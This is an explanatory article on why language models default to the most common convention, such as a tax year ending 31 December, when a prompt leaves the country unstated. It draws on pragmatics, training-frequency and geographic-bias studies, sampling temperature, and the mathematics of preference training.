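# How language models fill in unstated conventions with the most common pattern in their training data

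## Unstated conventions and the ways a model can respond

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People often ask these assistants questions whose correct answer depends on a fact they leave out. For example, the answer to "When does the tax year end?" depends on the country. In Britain it ends on 5 April, according to the government's guide *Self Assessment tax returns*. An Australian return covers 1 July to 30 June, according to *Tax time* on the government services site myGov. In India the tax year runs from 1 April to 31 March, under the legal text on the Income Tax Department's page *Definition of "tax year"* (2026).

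An American may have to specify their tax year as well as their country. The IRS, the federal tax agency, accepts a calendar year, which ends on 31 December, or a fiscal year, which ends on the last day of another month. A variant of the fiscal year lasts 52 or 53 weeks and need not end on the last day of a month. Anyone who keeps no books must use the calendar year, so knowing the country is enough to determine the date for that person, but it may not be enough for a company.

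A convention is one of several workable rules or practices for the same matter, such as when the tax year ends, and the right one depends on the place, group or project. When the law sets the convention, the relevant place is the jurisdiction, which is the country, state or region whose law applies. A locale is broader and includes a country or region together with the language, units and rules that people use there.

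A prompt, the text a user gives a model, is underspecified when it leaves out a fact needed to choose between several valid answers. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term similarly, as an omission after which "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". A model's default is the convention it adopts when the prompt names none. The majority convention is the one that appears most often in the relevant part of the model's training data.

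A model's default can differ from the majority convention, and neither has to match the rule that most users live under. If American pages made up most English writing on tax years, the majority convention would be a tax year ending on 31 December, even for a user in Mumbai who types in English. Asking a given model many times when the tax year ends, without naming a country, would show whether it also defaults to that date.

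### What the question leaves out

Ambiguous wording and missing knowledge can also produce the same wrong date. The philosopher Paul Grice gives an example of each in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). "He is in the grip of a vice" is ambiguous because it can mean that a man has a bad habit or that a workshop tool has hold of some part of him. In the other example, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and concludes that the speaker does not know which town.

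The tax question is plainly worded, and each of the four governments provides its own date, so it has neither problem. Even a model that knew every tax code in the world couldn't tell which date applies, because that depends on a fact about the user.

The distinction between unstated conventions and unclear wording is a little less clean than this suggests. Grice points out that a listener who hears "He is in the grip of a vice" must also work out who "he" is and when the speaker said it. One could similarly read "the tax year" as containing an unspoken "here", which would make the country part of the question's meaning. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the model has to get the country from somewhere either way.

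The distinction between a wrong assumption and missing knowledge matters more, because it affects how to interpret a mistake. If a user in Delhi gets 31 December, the model may have assumed the wrong country, or it may not have learned the Indian rule. The user can check by asking again and naming India. If the model then gives the right date, it had learned the rule and had only assumed the wrong country.

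### Why people leave it out

Grice's account of conversation explains why a sensible person would omit the country. He treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which each person says what its purpose requires at that point. Two of the maxims he derives from this are to be as informative as the exchange requires and to be no more informative than that. He had doubts about the second, because excess information might only waste time and a rule about relevance might already exclude it. In an office in Leeds, "When does the tax year end in the United Kingdom?" is an odd thing to ask a colleague, because the last four words add no information and might even suggest that some other country is relevant.

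The short version works because of what the colleague already knows and assumes. Grice lists what a hearer relies on to work out an unspoken implication: the meaning of the words, the assumption of cooperation, the context, and background knowledge. He adds that both parties have all of this available, and know or assume that they do. He was explaining how people hint at things, which is not quite the same as leaving out a country, but the hearer relies on the same things to fill in the omission.

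Philosophers and psychologists call this shared stock common ground. Something is common ground between two people only if each also knows that the other knows it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had emailed them together, her visit would have been common ground between them.

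People infer much of their common ground from very little evidence. Herbert Clark's chapter *Common ground* (1996) describes how they sort one another by nationality, profession, language or hobby, and infer from the category what the other person must know. When Clark learns that Ann is a New Zealander, he assumes that she knows the country's basic history, geography and customs. Another New Zealander could treat the customs themselves as common ground with her, but Clark, as an outsider, knows what kinds of things she knows and only a few of the details.

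This explains how people can leave the country unstated. The reason they so rarely think to state it has more to do with conventions themselves. David Lewis's account in *Convention* (1969) is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis starts from coordination problems, where each person does best by fitting in with the others and there is more than one way to do so. On a winding two-lane road, for example, a driver cares little whether to keep left or right, provided everyone else does the same.

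A convention is a regularity that goes on solving such a problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition, a regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation counts as a convention when five things hold:

1. everyone conforms to R;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
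4. everyone prefers that all conform to R, so long as at least all but one do;
5. there is a rival regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth condition keeps the convention going, because nobody gains by being the only driver on the other side of the road. The fifth makes the convention arbitrary, because the alternative would also have worked.

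People who follow a convention are mostly surrounded by others who follow it too, so they seldom have occasion to name it. Lewis thought they would at least know that an alternative existed, but the philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his counterexample of an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, even though it is still conventional. Similarly, a person who has only ever filed taxes in one country may not know that the tax year ends on a different date elsewhere, and can't be expected to mention a choice that has never come up.

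Tax years fit Lewis's definition only in part. They solve a coordination problem, since any twelve months would do as long as taxpayers and the tax office use the same ones. But the British guide also warns of interest and penalties for late filing, and an American who has adopted a tax year may need IRS approval to change it. Other conventions fit worse. Wayne Davis objects that fashion solves no coordination problem, because people do not usually care what others wear. Margaret Gilbert gives the example of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party, which can remain the convention in a circle where hardly anyone still does it. The looser definition of a convention, as one of several workable rules, covers these cases too. It also covers one person's private conventions, such as a programmer's own scheme for naming files. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can have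 conventions, as a way of coordinating with past and future selves.

The colleague in Leeds already knows which country the question is about. A model usually has to infer it from the prompt, earlier messages and whatever the application passes along, which may not include a location. There are often clues, such as a mention of pounds or rupees, which is strong evidence, or spelling, which is weaker. Even the phrase "tax year" helps a little, because other countries have used different terms. The Australian page uses "financial year", and Indian law used "previous year" and "assessment year" until the new Act took effect on 1 April 2026, as Rediff's *New Income-Tax Act 2025* (2026) explains.

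Beyond such clues, a model may have no information about which conventions apply. In 2025, *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* described current models as limited to context from their own past interactions with a user, without access to anything else the person does on a computer. Unlike Clark's human outsider, who can see that Ann is a New Zealander but does not know New Zealand's rules, a model may have learned the rules of dozens of countries in detail but have no information about which one the user is in.

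Giving the model the user's location helps but does not by itself create common ground. If the application supplies the user's country and the user doesn't know that the model has it, the two are like Fred and Barney with their separate emails. The model can also sound like the colleague without being in the same position. Models trained on human conversation can echo a partner's wording, much as people do when they reach an understanding, but *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether this reflects any underlying common ground.

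Users tend to write to a model as if to a person. Yang and colleagues find that developers do the same, expecting the model to fill the gaps with common sense.

### Five responses to the tax question

With no country to go on, a model can respond in five ways.

| Response | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "It ends on 31 December." |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming you file in the United States by the calendar year, it ends on 31 December." |
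| List of several conventions | "31 December for US calendar-year filers, 5 April in Britain, 30 June in Australia, 31 March in India." |
| General answer | "Each country sets its own date, so check with your tax authority." |
| Clarifying question | "Which country do you pay tax in?" |

The first two answers give the same date and rest on the same guess. They are equally good for an American who files by the calendar year. A sole trader in Leeds will see at once that the answer is for the wrong country if it states its assumption. Without that warning, the trader may believe the answer and put the wrong months' income on a return.

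The list avoids guessing and works well for four countries, but it would be tiresome for forty, and it still doesn't help anyone whose country is not on it. The general answer cannot be wrong, but it doesn't give the user a date. A clarifying question gets the missing fact but requires another exchange. A question counts as clarifying only if it comes before an answer or in place of one, so "It ends on 31 December; let me know if you're outside the US" is a stated assumption with an invitation to correct it.

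*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a study of real conversations, categorizes responses somewhat differently, labeling each turn by what it does for mutual understanding. The labels include clarifying and "overresponse", which means giving more than the other party reasonably asked for. A long list of countries would probably count as overresponse. An answer that goes ahead is a "next turn" whether or not it names its assumption, so these categories cannot separate the first two rows of the table. When a silent assumption is wrong, the user often corrects the misunderstanding, which the paper calls a "repair". Its example is a user who wanted JavaScript and got Python, where the unstated convention is the programming language.

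### From predicted text to a single answer

Which of these responses a user gets depends on two stages of training and on a step that runs each time the model writes.

Training begins with a large body of text. The program predicts the next word of a passage (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word), compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts itself slightly. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Given only the tax question, it might continue with a second question, as in an FAQ, or with a forum reply from someone in Ohio. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so after "The tax year ends on", the British, American, Australian and Indian dates can all get some of the probability.

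In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's judgements of which answer is better, and rewards for responses that meet some standard. As the model learns to treat a question as something to answer, the probabilities of its possible responses change. They can change so much that the model mostly gives one or a few of the many answers it has learned, which researchers call mode collapse.

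The last step, sampling, happens after training. The model supplies probabilities for the next word, and a fairly simple procedure picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the procedure always takes the most likely word, even a narrow lead for 31 December produces that date every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, some users will get 5 April. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the country may come up there, but sampling picks those words in the same way. Each choice also constrains the ones after it. After the model writes "5 April", the filing deadlines and penalties it gives will tend to be British as well, even if the answer never mentions Britain.

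## How frequency in training text becomes a default

Suppose the words "The tax year ends on" appear on 1,000 pages of a model's training text, followed by "31 December" on 600 pages, "5 April" on 300 and "31 March" on 100. If those five words are the model's only context, it has to make the same prediction for every page.

Training penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that actually followed. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the probabilities it gives to the three dates, the average penalty over the thousand pages is

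$$-(0.6\ln p_1 + 0.3\ln p_2 + 0.1\ln p_3)$$

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.90, when the model's probabilities match the shares in the text, which are 0.6 for December, 0.3 for April and 0.1 for March. Giving each date a third raises the loss to 1.10. An overconfident model that put 90% on December, 8% on April and 2% on March would have a loss of 1.21, because it gives too little probability to the dates on the other 400 pages. Training on text therefore teaches a model roughly how common each convention is, rather than to back the most common one.

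The result is a conditional probability, P(convention | prompt), which reads "the probability of the convention given the prompt". Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, calculated probabilities of this kind for countries. They gave base models such as GPT-2 the words "I live in" and worked out how likely each of 127 countries was to come next:

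$$P(\text{country}\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{P(\text{prompt followed by that country})}{\text{the same quantity, summed over all 127 countries}}$$

The probability of a name that spans several tokens, such as "Uganda" ("U", "g", "anda"), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Some countries also have several names, so the researchers added the probabilities of "UK" and "United Kingdom". Likewise, the probability of the American date is the sum of the probabilities of "31 December", "December 31", "the end of the calendar year" and every other way of writing it.

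If a user's exact words never appear in the training text, the model's prediction depends on passages that resemble them. This makes it hard to tell exactly which passages are relevant to a prompt, and therefore which convention is most common in them.

### How a cue shifts the odds

Cues such as spelling and currency change these probabilities. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability of one convention divided by that of another. For conventions A and B,

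$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{prompt, cue})}{P(B\mid \text{prompt, cue})}=\frac{P(A\mid \text{prompt})}{P(B\mid \text{prompt})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid A,\ \text{prompt})}{P(\text{cue}\mid B,\ \text{prompt})}$$

The last fraction is how often the cue appears with A divided by how often it appears with B. Suppose the user writes "organisation" with an s, and such spellings occur in 5% of passages with the American date and 75% of those with the British or Indian date. The odds of the American date over the British one start at 2 to 1. The cue divides them by 15, giving 1 to 7.5. The American, British and Indian shares go from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 9%, 68% and 23%.

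The spelling doesn't help distinguish Britain from India. The odds between them stay at 3 to 1 in favour of Britain, so a user in Mumbai now gets the British date instead of the American one. A mention of rupees would fix that. If rupees were 60 times as common in the Indian passages as in the British ones, the odds would become 20 to 1 in favour of India.

A model learns from text in which spellings, currencies and dates occur together, so a well-trained one should end up with probabilities similar to those from this multiplication, without doing it as a separate step. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) studies more generally how models infer a user's background from such cues and tailor their answers to it.

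Cues can be too weak to override a model's default. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) had models guess a user's race from prompts containing cues associated with Black users. When the cue was dialect, LLaMA-3.1 guessed "Black" for 14.5% of the prompts and GPT-5.2 for 9.7%. Without a cue, LLaMA-3.1 guessed "White" almost every time, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered that the race was unknown. Lopsided starting odds would produce the LLaMA pattern. If the odds start at 50 to 1 in favor of "White", a cue that reduces them tenfold still leaves them at 5 to 1, so "White" remains the most likely guess.

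Models may keep using the most common convention even when a user explicitly asks for another. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, had ten models answer general-knowledge questions, first in "English" and then in "British English", and classified each answer as closer to American or British usage. On the more formal set of questions, the request for British English reduced the share of American answers from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o, but only from 74% to 70% for StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model from a British developer. Depending on the model and the set of questions, between 30% and 70% of answers were still closer to American usage after the request.

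The language of the question is a cue too, though an imperfect one. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) found that models often give American answers to questions in other languages. One remedy is to label training text with its locale, as *MAPLE* (2026) does in pretraining. It tests the models on questions such as "Which grades are primary school?" under pairs of locales with different answers. A model passes only if its answer changes with the locale.

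### From shares to a single answer

A model that had learned the 60, 30 and 10 percent shares perfectly could still give the same date to everyone. This depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the random draw. At temperature $T$, an option with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100%, and in the limit the model always chooses it.

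| Setting | 31 December | 5 April | 31 March | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 2.8 |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 91% | 9% | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The last column gives $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of responses that give answer $i$. Ecologists developed this measure for counting species. It equals 3 when three answers are equally common and 1 when only one ever appears. *Geographic Bias and Diversity in AI Evaluation* (Liu, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use for counting the places that models name.

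For simplicity, the table treats each date as a single choice. A real model generates one token at a time, so wording matters. Suppose a convention has a 60% share, but writers split it evenly among three phrasings, each starting with a word that no other answer uses. Each of those first words then has a 20% probability. If a rival convention has a 30% share and everyone writes it the same way, a procedure that always picks the most likely token will produce the rival. The majority convention can therefore lose even when the model has learned its share correctly.

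Anyone who has to give one date without asking will be right most often by choosing the most common one. If users divided 60, 30 and 10 percent, as the text does, always answering 31 December would be right for 60% of them. Drawing at random in proportion to the shares would be right for only 46% ($0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2$), because the draw would have to match the user's date. But always answering 31 December would give the other 40% the wrong date every time.

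Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also makes invalid answers more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) asked a model to name a random US state. Higher temperatures evened out the probabilities of the states, but much of the probability went to answers that weren't states before the states came close to equal. For the tax question, that would mean some users getting a date that no country uses.

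Sampling at temperature 1 also preserves only the model's own probabilities, and post-training may already have moved those away from the frequencies in the training text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked for a digit at temperature 1 produced 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. At that temperature, the sampling step had not sharpened the model's probabilities.

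### Counting conventions in the training text

Testing whether defaults follow the majority requires counting how often each convention appears in the training text and comparing the counts with what models write. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers mostly work with open collections of text (corpora) and the models trained on them.

Spelling and vocabulary differences between British and American English are easy to count because both forms mean the same thing. Nayeem and Rafiei assembled 1,813 matched pairs and counted both forms in six open corpora, including Wikipedia, a collection of books and several large scrapes of the web. For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of the total. The American share ranged from 73% (Wikipedia) to 87% (books) for spelling, and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary.

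The researchers then classified whole passages as American or British, using the relative frequency of short phrases in American and British books. The classifier was right about 93% of the time on news articles of known origin. It put the American share of the six corpora at 72–80%. When no variety was specified, 66–79% of the ten models' answers were American.

Those ranges are close, as one would expect if models roughly reproduced the shares in their training text. The comparison is fairly loose, though. Several of the ten models have undisclosed training data, so the open corpora are only a stand-in. The classifier also has to label every answer British or American, even a 50-word answer with little that is distinctive of either. The study supports the claim that models default to the majority convention in their training text, but it is weaker evidence that they use that convention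 at the same rate.

In a more direct test of the probabilities, Nayeem and Rafiei wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the British or American form and measured each model's average penalty per token, calculated as in training. Models split British forms into more tokens on average, which could distort the result, so the main comparison used only pairs with the same number of tokens. All ten model versions still gave the British sentence a higher penalty. The ten were five base models and their post-trained counterparts, and the gap was larger after post-training in all five pairs. Since the gap already exists in the base models, post-training can't be its only source.

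In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public and searchable. They gave it openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing for each of 110 cultures. Then they searched the training text for each dish and garment. They called an item memorised for a culture if, among the documents mentioning it, an unusually large share linked it to that culture compared with the other cultures for which the model had produced it.

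The main results are rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated:

| What Li and colleagues compared | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents mentioning a culture, and the number of items memorised for it | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| How far a generic item outnumbers the memorised ones, and the number of cultures it turns up for | 0.52 | 0.55 |
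| A culture's documents on the topic, and how often its items turn up for other cultures | 0.72 | 0.76 |

All of these are positive and fairly strong. Frequency clearly matters, but it leaves a good deal of the ordering unexplained.

The second row describes items such as "chicken" and "shirt", which the model produced for at least half of all cultures. They made up 79% of the responses about food and 91% of those about clothing, whereas memorised items averaged about 4% and under 1%. The share of memorised items varied widely between cultures. Memorised dishes made up 42% of the food responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad.

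The odds formula helps explain why models produce generic items even when the prompt names a culture. Almost all the generic garments appeared at least a thousand times as often in the training text as the memorised ones. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against "kimono", the word "Japanese" would have to be over a thousand times as common near "kimono" as near "shirt" to make "kimono" the likelier completion. Answering "shirt" isn't necessarily a mistake, since most people in Japan do wear shirts. In the same way, however, a model could wrongly give a common tax rule where a rare one applies.

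The third row includes errors of this sort, such as when the model attributed kimonos, which it had memorised for Japan, to South Koreans. Li and colleagues studied only one 7-billion-parameter model in detail, and larger models may well retain more details specific to cultures that are rare in the training data.

Schwöbel and colleagues counted country names in a training corpus and found that the counts closely matched the probabilities models gave each country after "I live in". They also tried 955 versions of the prompt. The wording changed how much the models underpredicted some countries, but no version eliminated the underprediction. These were all base models completing a sentence, the setting where training frequency ought to predict output best.

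### Japan, Canada and Brazil

When assistants have to name a country, the best-known result is that they tend to say Japan. It comes from a 2025 paper by Zilong Liu, Krzysztof Janowicz and colleagues. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* tested six models from OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic with prompts such as "Describe people in a specific country. Pick one country." Each prompt went to a fresh session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, according to a later paper, *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026). GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured Japan. Across the six models, a few places dominated the answers, out of line with their real-world prominence.

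A second experiment, *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026), had 11 models give examples of 297 geographic categories. When asked to name one country, ChatGPT-4o favoured Canada.

In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) showed that a small change in a prompt's wording can change which country a model names most often. They sent GPT-5.1 two prompts, 200 times each, at temperature 0.3. For "Name a country, please." it answered Japan 168 times. For "Please name a country." the most common answer was Canada, with 104.

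The low temperature exaggerates this swing. A third country appeared only when the researchers raised the temperature to 1.0, so the other 32 answers to the first prompt were presumably Canada and the other 96 to the second were presumably Japan. If so, the odds of Japan over Canada fell from 5.25 to 0.92. Raising both numbers to the power 0.3 undoes the effect of the temperature and gives about 1.6 and 0.98, so moving "please" changed the underlying odds by an estimated factor of only 1.7. When a model's two leading answers are nearly tied, small differences in wording will change which one leads, and a low temperature makes that lead look like a firm preference.

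That accounts for much of the sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't explain why the answers flipped between only two countries. Even at temperature 1.0, the third country, Brazil, came up only occasionally. Web text mentions nearly two hundred countries, and a model that named countries in proportion to their mentions would name dozens of them in 200 attempts.

Comparing models makes frequency seem an even weaker explanation. At temperature 0.7, GPT-4.1 answered Brazil in 190 of 200 attempts, whereas GPT-5 mostly answered Japan and gave Brazil only four times. Both models come from OpenAI and presumably share a lot of training text, so it is unlikely that Brazil was by far the most common country in one model's data and rare in the other's.

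A model's default may depend on how often each country is named in response to a request for one, as in quizzes, language lessons and sample conversations, rather than on its total mentions. The shares in such text could be quite different, which would leave room for the frequency account. Janowicz and colleagues don't report a count of such text, so their results don't rule this out. But the shares would have to differ enormously between two models from the same company, and differences in post-training are a more plausible explanation.

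*Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* interprets these answers through prototype theory, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's account of how people categorise things. It holds that some members of a category are better examples than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. On this reading, a model asked for a country gives something like its most typical example, which need not be the country its training text mentions most. Many models share some prototypes. All 11 consistently named the San Diego Zoo as a zoo, ten named the Everglades as a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris as a city. Shared training text could also produce this agreement, so it distinguishes typicality from frequency less clearly than the disagreement over Brazil does.

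Janowicz and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a default by the lowest temperature at which some other answer appears more often than a chosen threshold. In the tax example, "5 April" exceeds a 5% threshold at a temperature of about 0.24, so 31 December would be a weak default. Other zoos replace the San Diego Zoo only at higher temperatures.

Conventions probably lie somewhere between the two kinds of evidence. A request to name any country has no correct answer and almost no context, so a model can fall back on a prototype. For the tax question, it can draw on a large body of text that states actual dates, just as it can draw on billions of examples for spelling. Nobody can work out a particular model's default from a corpus count alone. To find it, one would have to ask the model repeatedly, in several wordings and at the temperature its users get.

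### Shares of text, people and users

The share of training text that follows a convention can differ from the share of the world's population that uses it, and both can differ from the share of the model's users who do.

How often a country appears in text can differ widely from its share of people. Schwöbel and colleagues found that GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Relative to the number of English speakers, the model favoured Canada by a factor of about 35. Population does have some effect. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.52 between a country's population and how often its name occurs in the training data of the Pythia models, which would leave about three quarters of the variation to other causes.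 Mor-Lan and colleagues likewise find that, among countries sharing a language, models favour the more populous ones.

Training data does not represent countries in proportion to their populations, partly because people in some countries publish far more online than people in others. Developers then select from what is online. English accounts for roughly 50–60% of web content, by the figures that Nayeem and Rafiei cite, but for about 93% of GPT-3's training data. Image collections can be heavily skewed too. The review by Liu and colleagues recounts that 45% of the pictures in the 2011 version of ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, came from the United States. China and India, the two most populous countries, supplied about 1% and 2%.

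People seldom name a convention that everyone around them follows, so a very common practice can leave few traces in text. A page explaining when the tax year ends is more likely to be for newcomers, accountants or people who file in two countries than for someone who has filed on the same date for thirty years. The number of such pages reflects how often people explain a convention, which may differ a lot from how many people follow it.

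A model's users are yet another group. They have internet access, speak a language the model handles well and have a reason to choose that product. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish the development sample (the data behind a model) from the use population (the people who use it after release). The use population can change while the model stays the same. If an Indian bank puts an American model in its app, nearly all the app's users will need the Indian date, but the model's probabilities will not have changed.

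Some hypothetical numbers show what this does to accuracy:

| | 31 December | 5 April | 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training text | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of the world's people | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| Share of this model's users | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Always answering 31 December, the majority date in the text, is now right for only 30% of users. Sampling at temperature 1 is right for 29%. Always answering 31 March would be right for half of users, even though it is the rarest of the three dates in the text. Going by the world's population would also happen to give 31 March here, but it would mislead a developer whose users were mostly in Leeds.

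Even the share of all users is slightly too broad a measure for choosing a default, because only users who leave the detail out need one. Among people who ask about the tax year, those who don't name their country could come disproportionately from places where it seems too obvious to mention. A developer could estimate what share of them comes from each country by looking at conversations in which the country comes up later, such as when a user replies that the date is wrong.

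## How preference training narrows the choice to one answer

A base model that had learned the 60, 30 and 10 percent shares would sometimes give each of the three tax dates when sampled at temperature 1. But most users talk to assistants that have also been through preference training, a part of post-training that adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly.

In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

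$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly, and a score about 0.4 higher for A means that 60% of raters prefer A. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but fits the assistant to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The objective and its solution

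If one answer scores higher than all the others, a model that maximises its score and nothing else will give that answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that nobody would want this even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, they look for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

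$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities equal the base model's and grows as the difference increases. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form:

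$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

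If raters score the three tax dates equally, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for each date and cancels, so the shares stay at 60, 30 and 10 percent. This is true for any penalty above zero, however small. In theory, then, preference training doesn't change the relative shares of equally good answers, so something else must narrow the choice to one.

Even a slight preference among raters can make a model give the same answer almost every time. If 60% of raters prefer the American date to the British one, the reward gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4. With $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the odds of the American date over the British one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, raising them from 2:1 to about 115:1. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) make the more general point that a slight majority in annotation data can become a strong preference in the trained model.

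### Raters and familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters also favour familiar text when they have no preference based on content. They call this typicality bias. Their argument draws on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

As a measure of familiarity, they use the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to an answer. The reward then has two parts, the answer's real usefulness and a bonus for familiarity with weight $\alpha$:

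$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Putting this into the solution above turns the bonus into a power of the base probability, because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln p}=p^{\alpha/\beta}$. Multiplying by the base probability that was already there gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels again, but training now raises each base share to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. The tax shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing by their sum gives about 88.5%, 11% and 0.4%. A user who needs the Indian date got it one time in ten before this training and gets it about one time in 240 afterward.

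Sampling at a temperature of one third would have the same effect, but this change remains even at temperature 1.

The power applies to whole answers, not to conventions, so here too the majority convention can lose if people word it in several ways. If December's 60% is split evenly among three phrasings, cubing gives $3\times0.2^3=0.024$ for December and $0.3^3=0.027$ for April. After rescaling so that the total is 1, April, the British reading, leads by 52% to 46%.

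To check whether raters have such a bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both base models, with a standard error of about 0.07 in each case. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

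They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because the paired answers could differ in correctness and GPT-4 judged the answers in one of the four datasets. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance. If clearer answers are also more probable, part of the estimated bias is a justified preference for clarity.

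It's also hard to use these estimates to predict the size of the effect on a convention. The HelpSteer estimate uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of $n$ tokens, a bias of the measured kind gives a power of $1+\alpha/(n\beta)$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is a substantial 2.1 or so for a five-token answer, but only 1.06 for a hundred-token answer. A date in a long paragraph would hardly be affected, since changing it barely alters how familiar the whole paragraph seems. Typicality bias therefore more plausibly explains narrowing in one-line answers than in the long ones that assistants often write.

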